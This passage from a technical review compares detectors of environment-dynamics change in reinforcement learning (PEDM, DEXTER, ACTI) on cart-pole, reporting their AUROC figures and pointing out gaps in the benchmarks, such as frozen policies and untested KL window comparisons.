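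Severe changes are not always easier to detect than minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues tested both kinds of change to the dynamics of the cart-pole task. PEDM's AUROC was 0.59 to 0.82 on minor changes and 0.90 to 1.00 on severe ones. Their own detector, DEXTER, did worse on severe changes, scoring 0.72 to 0.76 on minor ones and 0.55 to 0.71 on severe ones. They attribute this to DEXTER's need for a window of readings, which was ten steps long in their tests. These results come from comparisons within episodes, so the effect of time may have distorted them.

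### What the tests leave out

None of these benchmarks tests a detector that directly compares transition counts from two windows using KL. The detectors they test learn what is normal in advance, then score each new step or short stretch of data. Most of the environments have continuous states, which rarely repeat. The results therefore do not show whether KL would do better or worse than PEDM or ACTI where counting is possible. Frozen Lake would be suitable for testing this, because its states recur and the simulator can produce matching runs in which the environment does not change.

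The benchmarks also stop at detection and keep the policy frozen, so they don't measure how much reward an update would recover or how much harm a false alarm would do. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* does link a two-window test to policy updates, but it measures the resulting reward, not the accuracy of the alarms.

A frozen policy also makes detection easier, because the agent's learning cannot cause false alarms. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva tested detectors during learning, but the detection delays varied widely between their few runs. For their preferred method, the delay after the reward change had a standard deviation of 196 episodes. They also trained agents without any change and compared the learning curves. Running the detectors on those agents too would show how many of the alarms after episode 20,000 would have occurred without the change.
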